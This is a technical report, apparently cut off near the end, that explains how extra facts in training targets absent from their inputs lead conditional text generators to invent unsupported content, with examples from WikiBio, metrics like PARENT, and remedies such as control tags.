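# Information Imbalance Between Training Inputs and Targets as a Cause of Unfaithful Generation

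## Faithful generation and the training pairs behind it

Many AI systems write text from source material, such as a biography from a table of facts, a summary from a news article, or a caption from a photograph. The output can read well and still contain statements that the source doesn't support. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations, or sometimes confabulations. "Unsupported content" is a plainer name that leaves open whether the statements are false.

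One explanation for unfaithful generation is that the people who wrote the training texts often knew and included details that are missing from the table or article now paired with each text. A model trained to imitate these texts learns to include such details. When it writes about a new case, its input doesn't supply them, so it fills in plausible ones.

This report concerns conditional generators, which are models that assign probabilities to possible outputs given an input and generate text by choosing among them. The input, or source, is the material the model generates text from. The target, or reference, is the text the model should learn to produce for that input. A training set is a large collection of these source-target pairs.

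### A linebacker and his college

Take an invented football player. The input is his infobox, the panel of facts beside a Wikipedia article:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Marcus Delwood |
| Born | May 3, 1988 |
| Position | Linebacker |

The target is the sentence "Marcus Delwood (born May 3, 1988) is a football linebacker who played in college at Ohio State."

A conditional generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its probability for a whole text y, given an input x, is a product:

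P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and everything written so far. Likelihood training adjusts the model to make the targets as probable as possible. After training, a decoding rule turns the probabilities into text, for instance by sampling from them or by always taking the most likely token.

Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, built a model of this kind for Wikipedia biographies. Their model receives each recent word of the sentence along with that word's place in the table, so after a number from the start of the birth-date field it can give a month a high probability. Most of the Delwood sentence works the same way, since the name, the date and the position can be copied from the table. No field gives information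 about the college, but training still raises the probability of "Ohio State" at that point.

"Football" is not in the box either, but a reader can infer it because a linebacker plays football. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, notes that a midfielder at Juventus must be a soccer player, whereas a birthplace of Paris only suggests that someone is French. Her human raters often marked sentences with such inferences "mostly faithful". These inferences are a grey area, but Ohio State is clearly unsupported because nothing in the box implies it.

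A training pair has an information imbalance when its target contains information that no one could infer from its input. The usual research term, source-reference divergence, is broader because it also covers targets that omit information from the input. Summaries are often meant to omit information, so only the additions matter here.

### Faithful, true, and neither

A statement is faithful if the input supports it, whether or not it is true. If the trained model writes that another linebacker played at Michigan when his box doesn't say so, the sentence is unfaithful even if he did play there. If the box has the wrong birth year and the model copies it, the sentence is faithful but false. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make this distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, using "factuality" for agreement with the world. They also note that some researchers use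 "factual" for agreement with the source.

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality follows *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. For an article about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, a model's summary correctly put the election in 2016, a year the article never mentions. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions where they are true and improve the summary, though they report no consensus on this. Whether an addition is true matters little to the question of cause, since true and false additions can come from the same tendency to add unsupported details.

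An unfaithful statement is either an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the input, or an extrinsic hallucination, which adds to it. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Dating the approval to 2021 in a summary would be an intrinsic hallucination, while claiming that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be extrinsic, since the article doesn't mention China.

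Papers draw the boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues drew it by where the words came from, so they count "former London mayoral candidate" as intrinsic because the model garbled terms from the article, even though the article merely fails to confirm the claim. More recently, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with reality, so a true addition does not count at all. The definition in Ji's survey is the useful one for tracing causes, because training targets with extra facts should teach a model to add facts, but there is no obvious reason they would teach it to turn 2019 into 2021. Maynez and colleagues suspect that the second kind of error occurs because the model represents the document badly.

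In *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) also distinguish open-ended tasks from other tasks. In open-ended tasks, such as writing a story from an opening line, the model has to create content, so its output can only fairly be checked against the world. In the rest, such as translation, the input holds everything the output needs, so the output is checked against the input. They put table-to-text writing in this second group, as the task's designers do, but the Delwood pair is an open-ended training example for a closed task. A model that learns from enough such examples will, as Maynez and colleagues put it, function more like an open-ended language model.

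### How the pairs come to be lopsided

Training requires many pairs, but large hand-curated collections are rare, as Filippova points out, so researchers look for data and text that already appear together. Lebret and colleagues used Wikipedia biographies with infoboxes, taking the infobox as input and the article's first sentence as target, so nobody had to write a target from the infobox. In *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2018) describe such data and texts as independently edited, and give the film-maker Robert Flaherty as an example. His infobox lists his wife, but the article also mentions that they married in 1914 and that she was nominated for an Academy Award, and neither fact is in the infobox.

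*Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) points out that tables tend to be compact and specific while the texts about them generalize, so some mismatch would remain even with careful pairing.

Other writers had good reason to know more than the input records contained. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, paired statistics from professional basketball games with reports by professionals and fans. They wanted a task whose texts mainly convey what is in the database, but their sample report describes the Miami players as battered and the starters as worn down by overuse, which points and rebounds do not record. News summaries have the same problem. The targets that Maynez and colleagues studied are the introductory sentences that journalists wrote for their own articles. These often include true information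 that appears nowhere in the text below, because a journalist who has put a fact in the introduction has no need to repeat it.

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined dialogue datasets in which crowdworkers received a snippet of text to draw on but had little incentive to stick to it. Some ignored the snippet, while others drew on what they already knew or took on a fictional persona. Most of the unsupported replies disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Few people would call that a fault in a human conversation partner, and Ji and colleagues accordingly find more tolerance for additions in dialogue than in summaries.

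Many projects pay people to write targets from the input alone. According to Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, the results are faithful but often lack variety in structure and style. Such targets can also contain unsupported details. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) shows a restaurant description from one such collection that calls the place reasonably priced, though the data includes no price. ToTTo compromises by having annotators start with real Wikipedia sentences, highlight the table cells that support them, and delete every phrase without support. In a sentence on the sprinter Gabriele Becker, they deleted the opening words about her German under-23 title and kept the part about the 1995 World Championships.

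### How the mismatch got a name

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had already described much of the mechanism in 2018. They argued that a phrase like "from 1914" is so common in sentences about marriages that a model will often produce it when no fact in the input supports it.

The name came from a different concern, about scoring. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) called reference texts "divergent" when they contain information that no system could get from the table. In their example, the infobox of the drummer Michael Dahlquist does not mention his band, Silkworm, but the reference does. BLEU is a standard metric that counts word sequences shared with the reference. It scores a sentence placing him in the Grateful Dead above one that correctly stops at "drummer", so tuning models on such a metric rewards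 guessing.

Later that year, Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) treated source-reference divergence as a cause of unfaithful generation in *Sticking to the Facts*. They argued that most systems ignore the divergence and are still trained to maximize the likelihood of the reference, which can encourage phrases that the source does not support. In their example, the reference sentence for Frank Lino mentions the Bonanno crime family and his role as an informant, neither of which a reader could infer from his infobox. A standard model described him as a criminal defense attorney, which is wrong but loosely related to the word "FBI" in the infobox. Tian and colleagues attributed this error to a combination of noisy data and model weaknesses. A year later, Filippova attributed unfaithful output primarily to the training data.

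Surveys published in 2022 made the idea standard, but with qualifications that later citations can easily drop. Ji and colleagues' *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* calls source-reference divergence the main cause of hallucination *from data*, and traces it either to heuristic pairing or to the nature of the task. It lists causes in training and inference separately, including decoding rules that increase variety and models that rely more on knowledge stored in their parameters than on the input. Li and colleagues call divergence one of the main reasons for extrinsic hallucinations, along with poor representation of the input and exposure bias. Exposure bias arises because a model continues human-written text in training but its own text in use, so one early error can lead to more.

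Two studies support this caution. Parikh and colleagues found that the best models of 2020 still wrote unfaithful sentences after training on ToTTo's cleaned targets. Dziri and colleagues found that most of the models they trained had a higher rate of unsupported replies than the human conversations. Imitation alone would have matched the human rate, so something else must raise it. Dziri and colleagues suggested exposure bias, decoding and earlier training on internet text, but did not test these separately.

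Surveys of large language models now treat the mismatch as one of many causes of hallucination. Cossio groups the causes under data, model and prompt. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) ties them to stages of the development cycle, as do Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, which names ten causes. They give mismatched summaries as an example of low-quality data and conclude that hallucinations rarely have a single cause. The mismatch has probably lost prominence partly because the surveys cover chatbots, which learn first from running text, where there is no separate source for a reference to diverge from.

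### The claim

The claim to test is that when training targets contain information missing from the inputs, likelihood training makes a conditional generator produce that kind of information, which the model fills in with plausible guesses when it is used.

That makes imbalance a cause, but ToTTo already shows that it can't be the only one. The claim also isn't limited to tables, or even to text. Researchers seem comfortable with that generality. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) includes a poll of 24 first authors of hallucination papers, and few of them picked the task or the input type as important for sorting hallucinations.

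Comparing datasets gives weak evidence that divergence causes unfaithful generation, because the datasets can also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues treat divergence as the main reason the same summarizer does much worse on BBC articles than on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. But as Maynez and colleagues note, a model cannot do the BBC task by copying sentences from the article, which is the easiest way to stay faithful.

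A better test changes only the imbalance. It adds unsupported phrases to the training targets or removes them, retrains the same model, and counts the unsupported phrases in the output. If that count does not change, the claim fails for that case. The claim would also be in doubt if the model's inventions did not resemble the additions in the targets, for example if the targets named hundreds of colleges missing from the inputs but the model invented spouses instead. If a change in decoding alone removed the inventions, the result would be harder to interpret, because a cautious decoding rule can hide a tendency the model learned in training.

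## Why likelihood training turns missing information into invention

Let X be the input, Y the target, and Z the facts about the subject that the target's writer knew but the input leaves out. For Marcus Delwood, X is the infobox, Y is the sentence and Z is his college. Even if every target is true and the training set is arbitrarily large, a model that learns its task perfectly will add colleges to sentences generated from infoboxes that list none.

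### What the best possible model learns

On each training pair, a model q has a loss of −log q(y | x), which is small if the model gave the target a high probability. The average of this loss over the training distribution p has two parts:

average loss = H(Y | X) + KL(p ‖ q)

The conditional entropy H(Y | X) measures how unpredictable the target remains given the input, and it does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q(y | x) equals p(y | x), so the best possible model produces each text exactly as often as human writers do for that input.

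The human writers, though, knew Z as well. Their habits, as they look to someone who has only the input, are a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z), summed over all values of z

Here p(z | x) is the share of players with such an infobox who attended college z, and p(y | x, z) is the chance that a writer who knows the college produces the sentence y. Anyone could generate text with the same frequencies by picking a college at random according to the shares, then writing what an informed writer would write about a player from there. A real model need not follow these two steps, but its output looks the same. It reads as if the writer knew the player's college, even though the college named is only typical of players with such an infobox.

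The probability the model gives each college depends on the input, which is why its inventions tend to be plausible. If the infobox gave a hometown in Ohio, Ohio State would become more likely and the model would be right more often. A sentence naming Ohio State would be just as unfaithful, though, because a hometown doesn't imply a college.

Leaving the college out would be the faithful choice, but likelihood training penalizes it. If writers name a college in 60% of sentences, a model that also names one 60% of the time has an average loss of 0.97 bits on that choice (using base-2 logarithms), while a model that names one 1% of the time has a loss of about 4 bits. A model that never named a college would give most of the targets a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. Li and colleagues observe that word-level likelihood does not necessarily reward a model for being faithful.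 When targets contain information missing from the inputs, faithfulness raises the loss.

### Hidden facts and harmless variation

A high H(Y | X) does not by itself mean trouble. It splits into two quantities that have very different consequences:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z)

The conditional mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the target Y reveals about the hidden facts Z when the input X is already known. The remaining entropy H(Y | X, Z) measures the uncertainty about the target when both the input and those facts are known, such as whether the writer chose "played in college at" or "attended".

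The model has to guess both the wording and the missing facts, but a guess about wording can't make the text wrong about the player. In translation, for example, a sentence usually has many good translations, so a translator's exact words are hard to predict, but a careful translation adds no information to the original. Measuring a dataset's information imbalance by how hard its targets are to predict would therefore overstate it.

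For this split to work, Z must include only facts about the subject. If Z also included the writer's identity, a turn of phrase could reveal it, and harmless style would count as hidden information. Even with Z defined this way, H(Y | X, Z) is not always harmless, because it also covers writers' mistakes. If writers sometimes misremember a player's birth year, no hidden fact about the player explains the error, and a model that imitates them will also get some years wrong.

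### The college example in numbers

Suppose the infobox gives no clue to a player's college, and writers name the college 60% of the time, whichever one it is. Of the players, 20% went to Ohio State, 10% to one other college, and 1% to each of seventy more. The example treats each college name as a single token and ignores other variation in wording.

With these shares, the uncertainty about a player's college is 5.45 bits. Only 60% of targets name the college, so I(Y; Z | X) is 0.6 × 5.45, or about 3.27 bits. The choice of whether to name one adds 0.97 bits. The college, which is hidden from the model, therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the 4.24 bits the model cannot predict.

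If the best possible model samples at random from its probabilities, 60% of its outputs include a college. Each sampled college has a 0.2² + 0.1² + 70 × 0.01², or 5.7%, chance of matching the player's own. About 57% of all outputs therefore include a wrong college, and about 3% include the right one. The infobox supports neither, so all 60% are unfaithful.

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Where the sentence could either end or name a college, the model assigns a 60% probability to continuing, so it always continues. It then picks the most likely college, Ohio State, for every player. This is wrong for 80% of them, assuming that players whose targets omit the college attended each college in the same proportions as the rest.

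A small change in the targets reverses the result for greedy decoding. If only 40% of the targets include a college name, greedy decoding always ends the sentence early and produces no college name. Sampling still produces a wrong one in about 38% of outputs.

Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences as it generates and picks the one with the highest total probability. When 60% of targets name a college, the sentence without a college has a probability of 0.40. The sentence with Ohio State has a probability of only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, because many colleges share the 60%. A search that keeps just two candidates would find the shorter sentence, as long as it does not adjust scores to favor length. It would pick the Ohio State sentence only if more than five in six targets named a college.

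| Decoding rule | 60% of targets name a college | 40% of targets name a college |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Wrong college in 57% of outputs | Wrong college in 38% of outputs |
| Greedy | Wrong college in 80% of outputs | No college |
| Likeliest whole sentence | No college | No college |

Within each column, the learned probabilities are the same and only the decoding differs. A developer who switched from beam search to sampling would see colleges appear in the output because the model had already assigned them some probability.

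But randomness does not always make matters worse. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* cites a finding that top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most likely tokens, is associated with more hallucination, and suggests that the randomness itself may be the cause. The 40% column fits this finding. In the 60% column, sampling names a college less often than greedy decoding does, although each college it names is more likely to be wrong (94% versus 80%).

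Greedy decoding could also help explain why most of Dziri and colleagues' dialogue models produced unsupported replies more often than humans did. If writers add a certain kind of unsupported detail 60% of the time, a model that decodes greedily will add it every time. It will also leave out details that writers add less than half the time, so its outputs should drift toward a stock sentence with a fixed set of inventions.

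### Facts in the input that a model cannot use

The example assumes that the infobox holds no clue, but an input can also contain a fact that a particular model can't extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with intercepted messages in code. In Shannon's information theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans because unlimited computation would break the code, but a reader who can't break it learns nothing from them.

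Their definition fixes a family of models, 𝒱, that the reader is able to use. The entropy H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in the family can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If the family contains every possible model, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For a smaller family, processing the data can increase usable information, though it never increases Shannon information. For example, decoding a message raises its usable information from almost nothing to a lot.

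*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits this definition, though it uses the example to make a point about poor models. A trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it, has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" with "his mind". The input includes the pronoun, but the model predicts the next word only from "out of", so if the two sentences are equally common it must be wrong at least half the time.

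Computation can make information usable in modern models too. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled out the word letter by letter in its reasoning and reached the correct answer, 1.

In the mixture formula, a fact that the model cannot extract behaves just like a hidden one, and the best model in the family again fills in a typical value. Suppose Delwood's infobox showed his college only as a picture of the Michigan logo, and the model could read only text. A guess of "Ohio State" would then contradict the input, which makes it an intrinsic hallucination. Guessing can therefore contradict the input as well as add to it, and pairs that look balanced to a human reader may be imbalanced for the model.

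Filippova uses this kind of comparison to find unsupported words in targets. She trains two models with the same architecture on the same targets, one with the source and one without it. The average difference between their losses would estimate the usable information in the source, but she looks at individual words. She treats a word as probably unsupported if the model without the source has the lower loss on it. Suppose a target describes someone as a French writer, but the source mentions the profession and not the nationality. After "is a", the model with the source puts most of its probability on "writer". The model without it spreads its probability over many continuations, including nationalities, so it gives "French" a higher probability.

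The method depends on the informed model being imperfect. An ideal model would have learned how often writers add a nationality that the source omits, and would give "French" about the same probability as the blind model does. Real conditional models evidently assign more probability to words related to the source than the mixture formula would predict.

Information can also get lost after the model has read it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) compares how much information about the right answer is in a model's output with how much is in its internal state. It calls the ratio of the first to the second routing efficiency, which lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the internal state contains the answer, but the answer has almost no effect on the output. Adding the fact to the input would not fix such an error, because the fact is already inside the model.

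### A lower bound on falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a different proof, the best-known one, that ordinary training leads language models to invent things. They show that a calibrated model must err at a certain rate on arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated if, among the statements it produces with a given probability, the average frequency in real text equals that probability.

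The proof relies on an old estimate from statistics, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear in it exactly once, then the next fact to come along has roughly a 20% chance of being new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data. It has no means of telling which of those are true, and nearly all of them are false, so it will produce falsehoods about 20% of the time. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets of n documents:

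hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the lower bound on that rate can't be much higher than the one they prove.

Some of the assumptions favor the model. The training data contains no errors, the world doesn't change, each document states at most one fact, and there is no prompt to lead the model astray. The proof depends more on two other assumptions. Falsehoods must vastly outnumber facts, and all the statements missing from the training data must be equally likely to be true, though a weaker version of the proof relaxes the second. The college example fits both poorly. With 72 colleges, there are only 71 false options for each true one, and 300 ÷ 71 is more than 4, so the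 bound falls below zero. The colleges are also far from equally likely.

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version closes part of the gap by adding prompts and the answer "I don't know". Each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of equally likely ones, and the training responses are sometimes that answer and sometimes "I don't know". This is close to the college example, where writers name the college in 60% of sentences and leave it out of the others. The number of wrong options now matters much less, since the penalty for having few of them is 2 ÷ 71, or about 3 percentage points.

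Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that falsehoods are unavoidable in a calibrated model because it gives some probability to statements outside its training data. They call this innovation. Since the training data is true, a model can't state a falsehood without innovating, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, state falsehoods. They also show that a larger training set does not remove the falsehoods as long as the model keeps innovating.

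These results differ from the mixture argument in how a perfect model behaves. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) traces falsehoods to the limits of a finite training set. A perfect predictor trained on unlimited true text would state no falsehoods, because the text it imitates contains none. In the mixture argument, even a perfect predictor adds the colleges.

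Both can be right, because Delwood's name helps the model only if he appears in the training data. An unlimited training set would include sentences about him, and a model that had learned his college from them would never name a wrong one. It would still name his college 60% of the time when the infobox gives none, and those sentences would be true but unfaithful to the infobox. For a player missing from the training data, the best the model can do is fall back on the shares. More sentences about other players would make its estimate of those shares more accurate but would add no information about him.

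Kalai and Vempala see "no clear statistical argument" for why a model with a source document must add to it, since someone could check each output against the source and discard the bad ones. This is a fair point, and it is consistent with the mixture formula, which describes the model's output before any filtering. They also note that hallucination can be unnecessary when the facts are in the prompts and not in the completions, which amounts to saying that balanced pairs create no need for invention.

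### Scans with more than one right answer

In some medical imaging tasks, even unlimited training data would not determine the correct output. Some systems translate one kind of scan into another so that a patient needs fewer scans. In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration distinguish two cases. In the first, each image of one kind corresponds to exactly one image of the other, so a wrong output means that the model failed to learn the correspondence. In the second, no unique correspondence exists. A PET scan records the activity of a radioactive tracer in the body, while a CT scan records how tissue absorbs X-rays. Many different CT images could go with the same PET image, so Granstedt and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "must be expected" and advise against using generative models for the task.

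They add that a model given an input can still invent features unrelated to it. They cite a model, built to translate between two types of MRI scan, that added tumors absent from the original. In another case, a system for sharpening CT images added two loops of bowel, and only a comparison with the full-quality scan showed that they weren't real.

In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) study such realism in image restoration, where a model must recover an original from a damaged or incomplete copy. They measure realism by how closely the model's outputs for a given copy match the distribution of originals that could have produced it. Likelihood training aims at the same kind of match. They prove that a perfect match at least doubles the uncertainty left by the damaged copy, where uncertainty means the spread of the restoration errors.

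A simple example shows where the factor of two comes from. Let the original be a single number with a variance of 1, and let the copy be that number plus noise, also with a variance of 1. Given only the copy, the possible originals have a variance of 1/2. A cautious model outputs the middle of this range, so its errors have a variance of 1/2. A realistic model outputs a random value from the range. That value and the true one are two independent draws, so their difference has twice the variance, which is 1. Random sampling of colleges is also less accurate than a cautious guess. It is right in 5.7% of the cases where it names a college, while always guessing the most common one is right in 20%.

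Both strategies have drawbacks for images. The cautious answer is an average of many possible images, so it tends to look blurred, while Cohen and colleagues found more hallucinated detail in their experiments as the algorithms became more realistic. A sentence can end before it states a missing detail, but a CT image has to show something in every pixel.

### Where real models depart from the ideal

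The mixture argument describes a model that matches its training distribution exactly. No real model does, but likelihood training pushes models partway there. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper shows that if a model gave too much or too little total probability to its likelier outputs, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training should correct this miscalibration. GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining. But calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated without knowing anything about the next day's weather. GPT-4 could therefore be well calibrated and still be far from the best possible model.

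Later training can move a model further from the distribution of its training text. GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer rather than outputs that match a body of text. The mixture formula describes the model before this training, so the resulting chatbot may invent information more or less often than the formula predicts.

Limited memory can also cause invention. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a model sees every true fact during training, so nothing is missing, and all other claims are false. If the facts follow no pattern and the model can retain only R nats of information about each (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then a model that recognizes every true fact must also accept at least a fraction e^(−R) of the false claims. With ten bits per fact, it would accept at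 least about one false claim in a thousand. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim reduces these errors but makes the model reject some true facts. The result holds in the limit where true facts are a tiny share of all claims.

Other rival explanations do not involve missing or forgotten facts. Kalai and colleagues list two such causes of error: questions unlike any in the training data, such as whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead, and mistakes in the training text that a model repeats. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, adds another: the way a model combines the partial knowledge of its components can make it more confident than any of them justifies. Changing the balance of the training pairs would not affect any of these causes, so experiments that change it can distinguish them from imbalance.

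### Four remedies

If the mixture argument is right, developers can intervene in four ways. They can cut the unsupported parts out of the targets so that the model does not learn to imitate them. They can add what the writers knew to the inputs, which moves facts from Z into X. They can keep the pairs but label the imbalanced ones in the input, so that the model learns the two styles separately, and then request the balanced style when they use the model. Finally, they can reward abstaining as well as imitation. In the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2026, an abstention might receive 75% of the credit for a correct answer. Naming a college would then score better on average than abstaining only if the model were more than 75% sure of it, so a model that is 20% sure of Ohio State would do better to abstain.

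## Biographies written from Wikipedia infoboxes

Researchers have tested most of these remedies on WikiBio, the real dataset behind examples like Marcus Delwood's. Lebret and colleagues built it from every biography with an infobox in the September 2015 English Wikipedia, pairing each of the 728,321 infoboxes with the first sentence of its article. The target sentences average 26.1 tokens, of which 9.5 also appear in the infobox. The remaining tokens include words like "was" and "a", so this overlap alone does not measure how much information is missing from the infobox.

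Dhingra and colleagues measured that more directly by having three crowdworkers judge each pair in a sample. By majority vote, 62% of the targets contained information that a reader could not infer from the table. The workers' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because they differed on which inferences were reasonable. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar share, with raters judging 68% of targets less than fully factual. The study's automatic labels marked about 24% of the words in targets as unsupported. Most WikiBio pairs are therefore imbalanced, even though the table supports most of the words in a typical target.

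In an example from the original WikiBio paper, a model fills such a gap. Frederick Parker-Rhodes was a linguist, mycologist and computer scientist, but his infobox has no entry that directly gives his occupation. One version of the model, which could use only the table positions of the words it had just written, described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. Lebret and colleagues attribute the error to this being the most common occupation on Wikipedia for someone who has died. Another version, trained on the same pairs, could also use all the field names and words in the infobox, and it described him as a British computer scientist.

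### Scoring a sentence against the table

Because BLEU rewards guessing, Dhingra and colleagues propose a metric called PARENT instead. They compare the two metrics on three possible sentences about Michael Dahlquist, the drummer whose band, Silkworm, appears in the target but not in the infobox.

| End of the sentence | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
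| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The output that names the wrong band gets the best BLEU score because the words around the name, such as "in the" and "band", match the target. BLEU also penalizes outputs shorter than the target, so an output that leaves out the band loses points for both the missing matches and its length.

PARENT (Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table) compares the output with both the target and the table. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. For each length from one to four words, precision is:

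precision = Σ count(g) × [r(g) + (1 − r(g)) × w(g)] ÷ Σ count(g)

The sums run over the n-grams g in the output. r(g) is the fraction of g's occurrences that match the target, and w(g) estimates how well the table supports g. In the simplest version, w(g) is the fraction of g's words that appear in the table. "Washington" is missing from Dahlquist's target but appears in his infobox, so it gets full credit, while "Grateful" gets none.

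Recall has two parts:

target recall = Σ matches(g) × w(g) ÷ Σ count(g) × w(g)

table recall = average over table entries of (words of the entry found in order in the output ÷ words in the entry)

Target recall is summed over the n-grams in the target. "Silkworm" has a weight of zero in these sums, so omitting it does not lower target recall. Overall recall is (target recall)^(1−λ) × (table recall)^λ, where λ sets how much the table counts. The PARENT score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, each first averaged over the four n-gram lengths.

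Dhingra and colleagues checked PARENT against 8,800 human comparisons of WikiBio sentences. Its average correlation with the human rankings of models was 0.84, compared with 0.48 for BLEU and about zero for ROUGE, another metric that uses only the target. Across 13 settings of one model, ROUGE's correlation was −0.59, so tuning the model on ROUGE would tend to select worse settings. PARENT is much less reliable for single sentences, where it matched human judgments of which of two sentences was better only 60% of the time.

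PARENT also gives full credit to an unsupported word if the target happens to contain it. The mixture argument predicts that models guess typical values, and a guess like "American" will often match. Dhingra and colleagues consider such matches unlikely, which is reasonable for a band like Silkworm but less so for common values. PARENT precision therefore probably understates how much models invent, so human ratings are the better evidence.

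A metric that penalizes invented content can also serve as a training signal. Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues (2020), in *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a model with the usual likelihood objective, then had it generate two sentences for each table, one by random sampling and one by greedy decoding. If the sampled sentence had the higher PARENT score, training made it more likely, and otherwise less likely. The loss gave this reward a weight of 0.9 and likelihood a weight of 0.1. When the reward had nearly all the weight, PARENT scores rose further but fluency fell sharply.

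On WikiBio, the reward raised the main model's PARENT precision from 78.7 to 80.0 and its recall from 45.2 to 46.6, without making sentences shorter. Raters found 72.6% of its outputs factual, compared with 32.1% of the targets. They did not see outputs from the same model before the reward training, so the ratings don't show how much of the gap is due to the reward.

### A knob for unsupported content

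Filippova's method keeps every pair and the model's architecture, and adds only a tag to each input. The tag tells the model roughly how much of the target is unsupported. She estimated this in two ways. The first is simple word overlap:

noise = 1 − (target words that also appear in the source ÷ all target words)

The second method uses her pair of models, an informed one trained with the source and a blind one trained without it. The noise score is the fraction of the target's tokens that the informed model predicted wrongly and to which the blind model gave a higher probability. This method penalizes reasonable inferences less. For example, one target calls Ozren Nedoklan a Yugoslav footballer and manager, though his infobox gives no occupation. The target is noisy by word overlap, but the second method gives it a noise score of zero because the names of his clubs and a field for his years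 as manager imply both jobs.

She sorted the scores into five bins and gave each bin its own tag. When the trained model writes about a new person, it always receives the tag for the cleanest bin. In terms of the mixture formula, the model learns p(y | x, tag), and the writers of the biographies in the cleanest bin rarely added facts that weren't in the infobox.

Raters judged outputs for 200 tables. The last row is a competing method by Tian and colleagues, called confident decoding.

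| Model | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knob | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Knob, word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Knob, two models | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |
| Confident decoding | 95% | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |

This is good evidence that imbalance is a cause. The first three models learned from the same sentences, so cleaner text can't explain the difference. Reversing the control setting also makes the same trained model add more unsupported content.

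Length may be a confound, since short sentences have less room for invention and the word-overlap tag may partly mark short targets. The two-model version is more convincing because it covers as many table cells as the model without a knob and is still 15 points more faithful. Its BLEU score fell from 41.0 to 36.1, but a model that stops copying the targets' additions should lose BLEU points. A third of its outputs were still not fully faithful, either because the cleanest bin is not fully clean or because something else also causes errors.

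### Training on the supported words

A tag describes a whole sentence, even if only one phrase in it is unsupported. Tian and colleagues instead give each word a confidence score:

C = A + (1 − A) × P_B

The attention score A lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the model relied on the source for a given word. P_B is the word's probability under a second language model, which learns stock phrasing but as little as possible about particular people. A name copied from the infobox has a high A, and "born" has a high P_B. A word with a low A and a low P_B probably states a fact that didn't come from the source.

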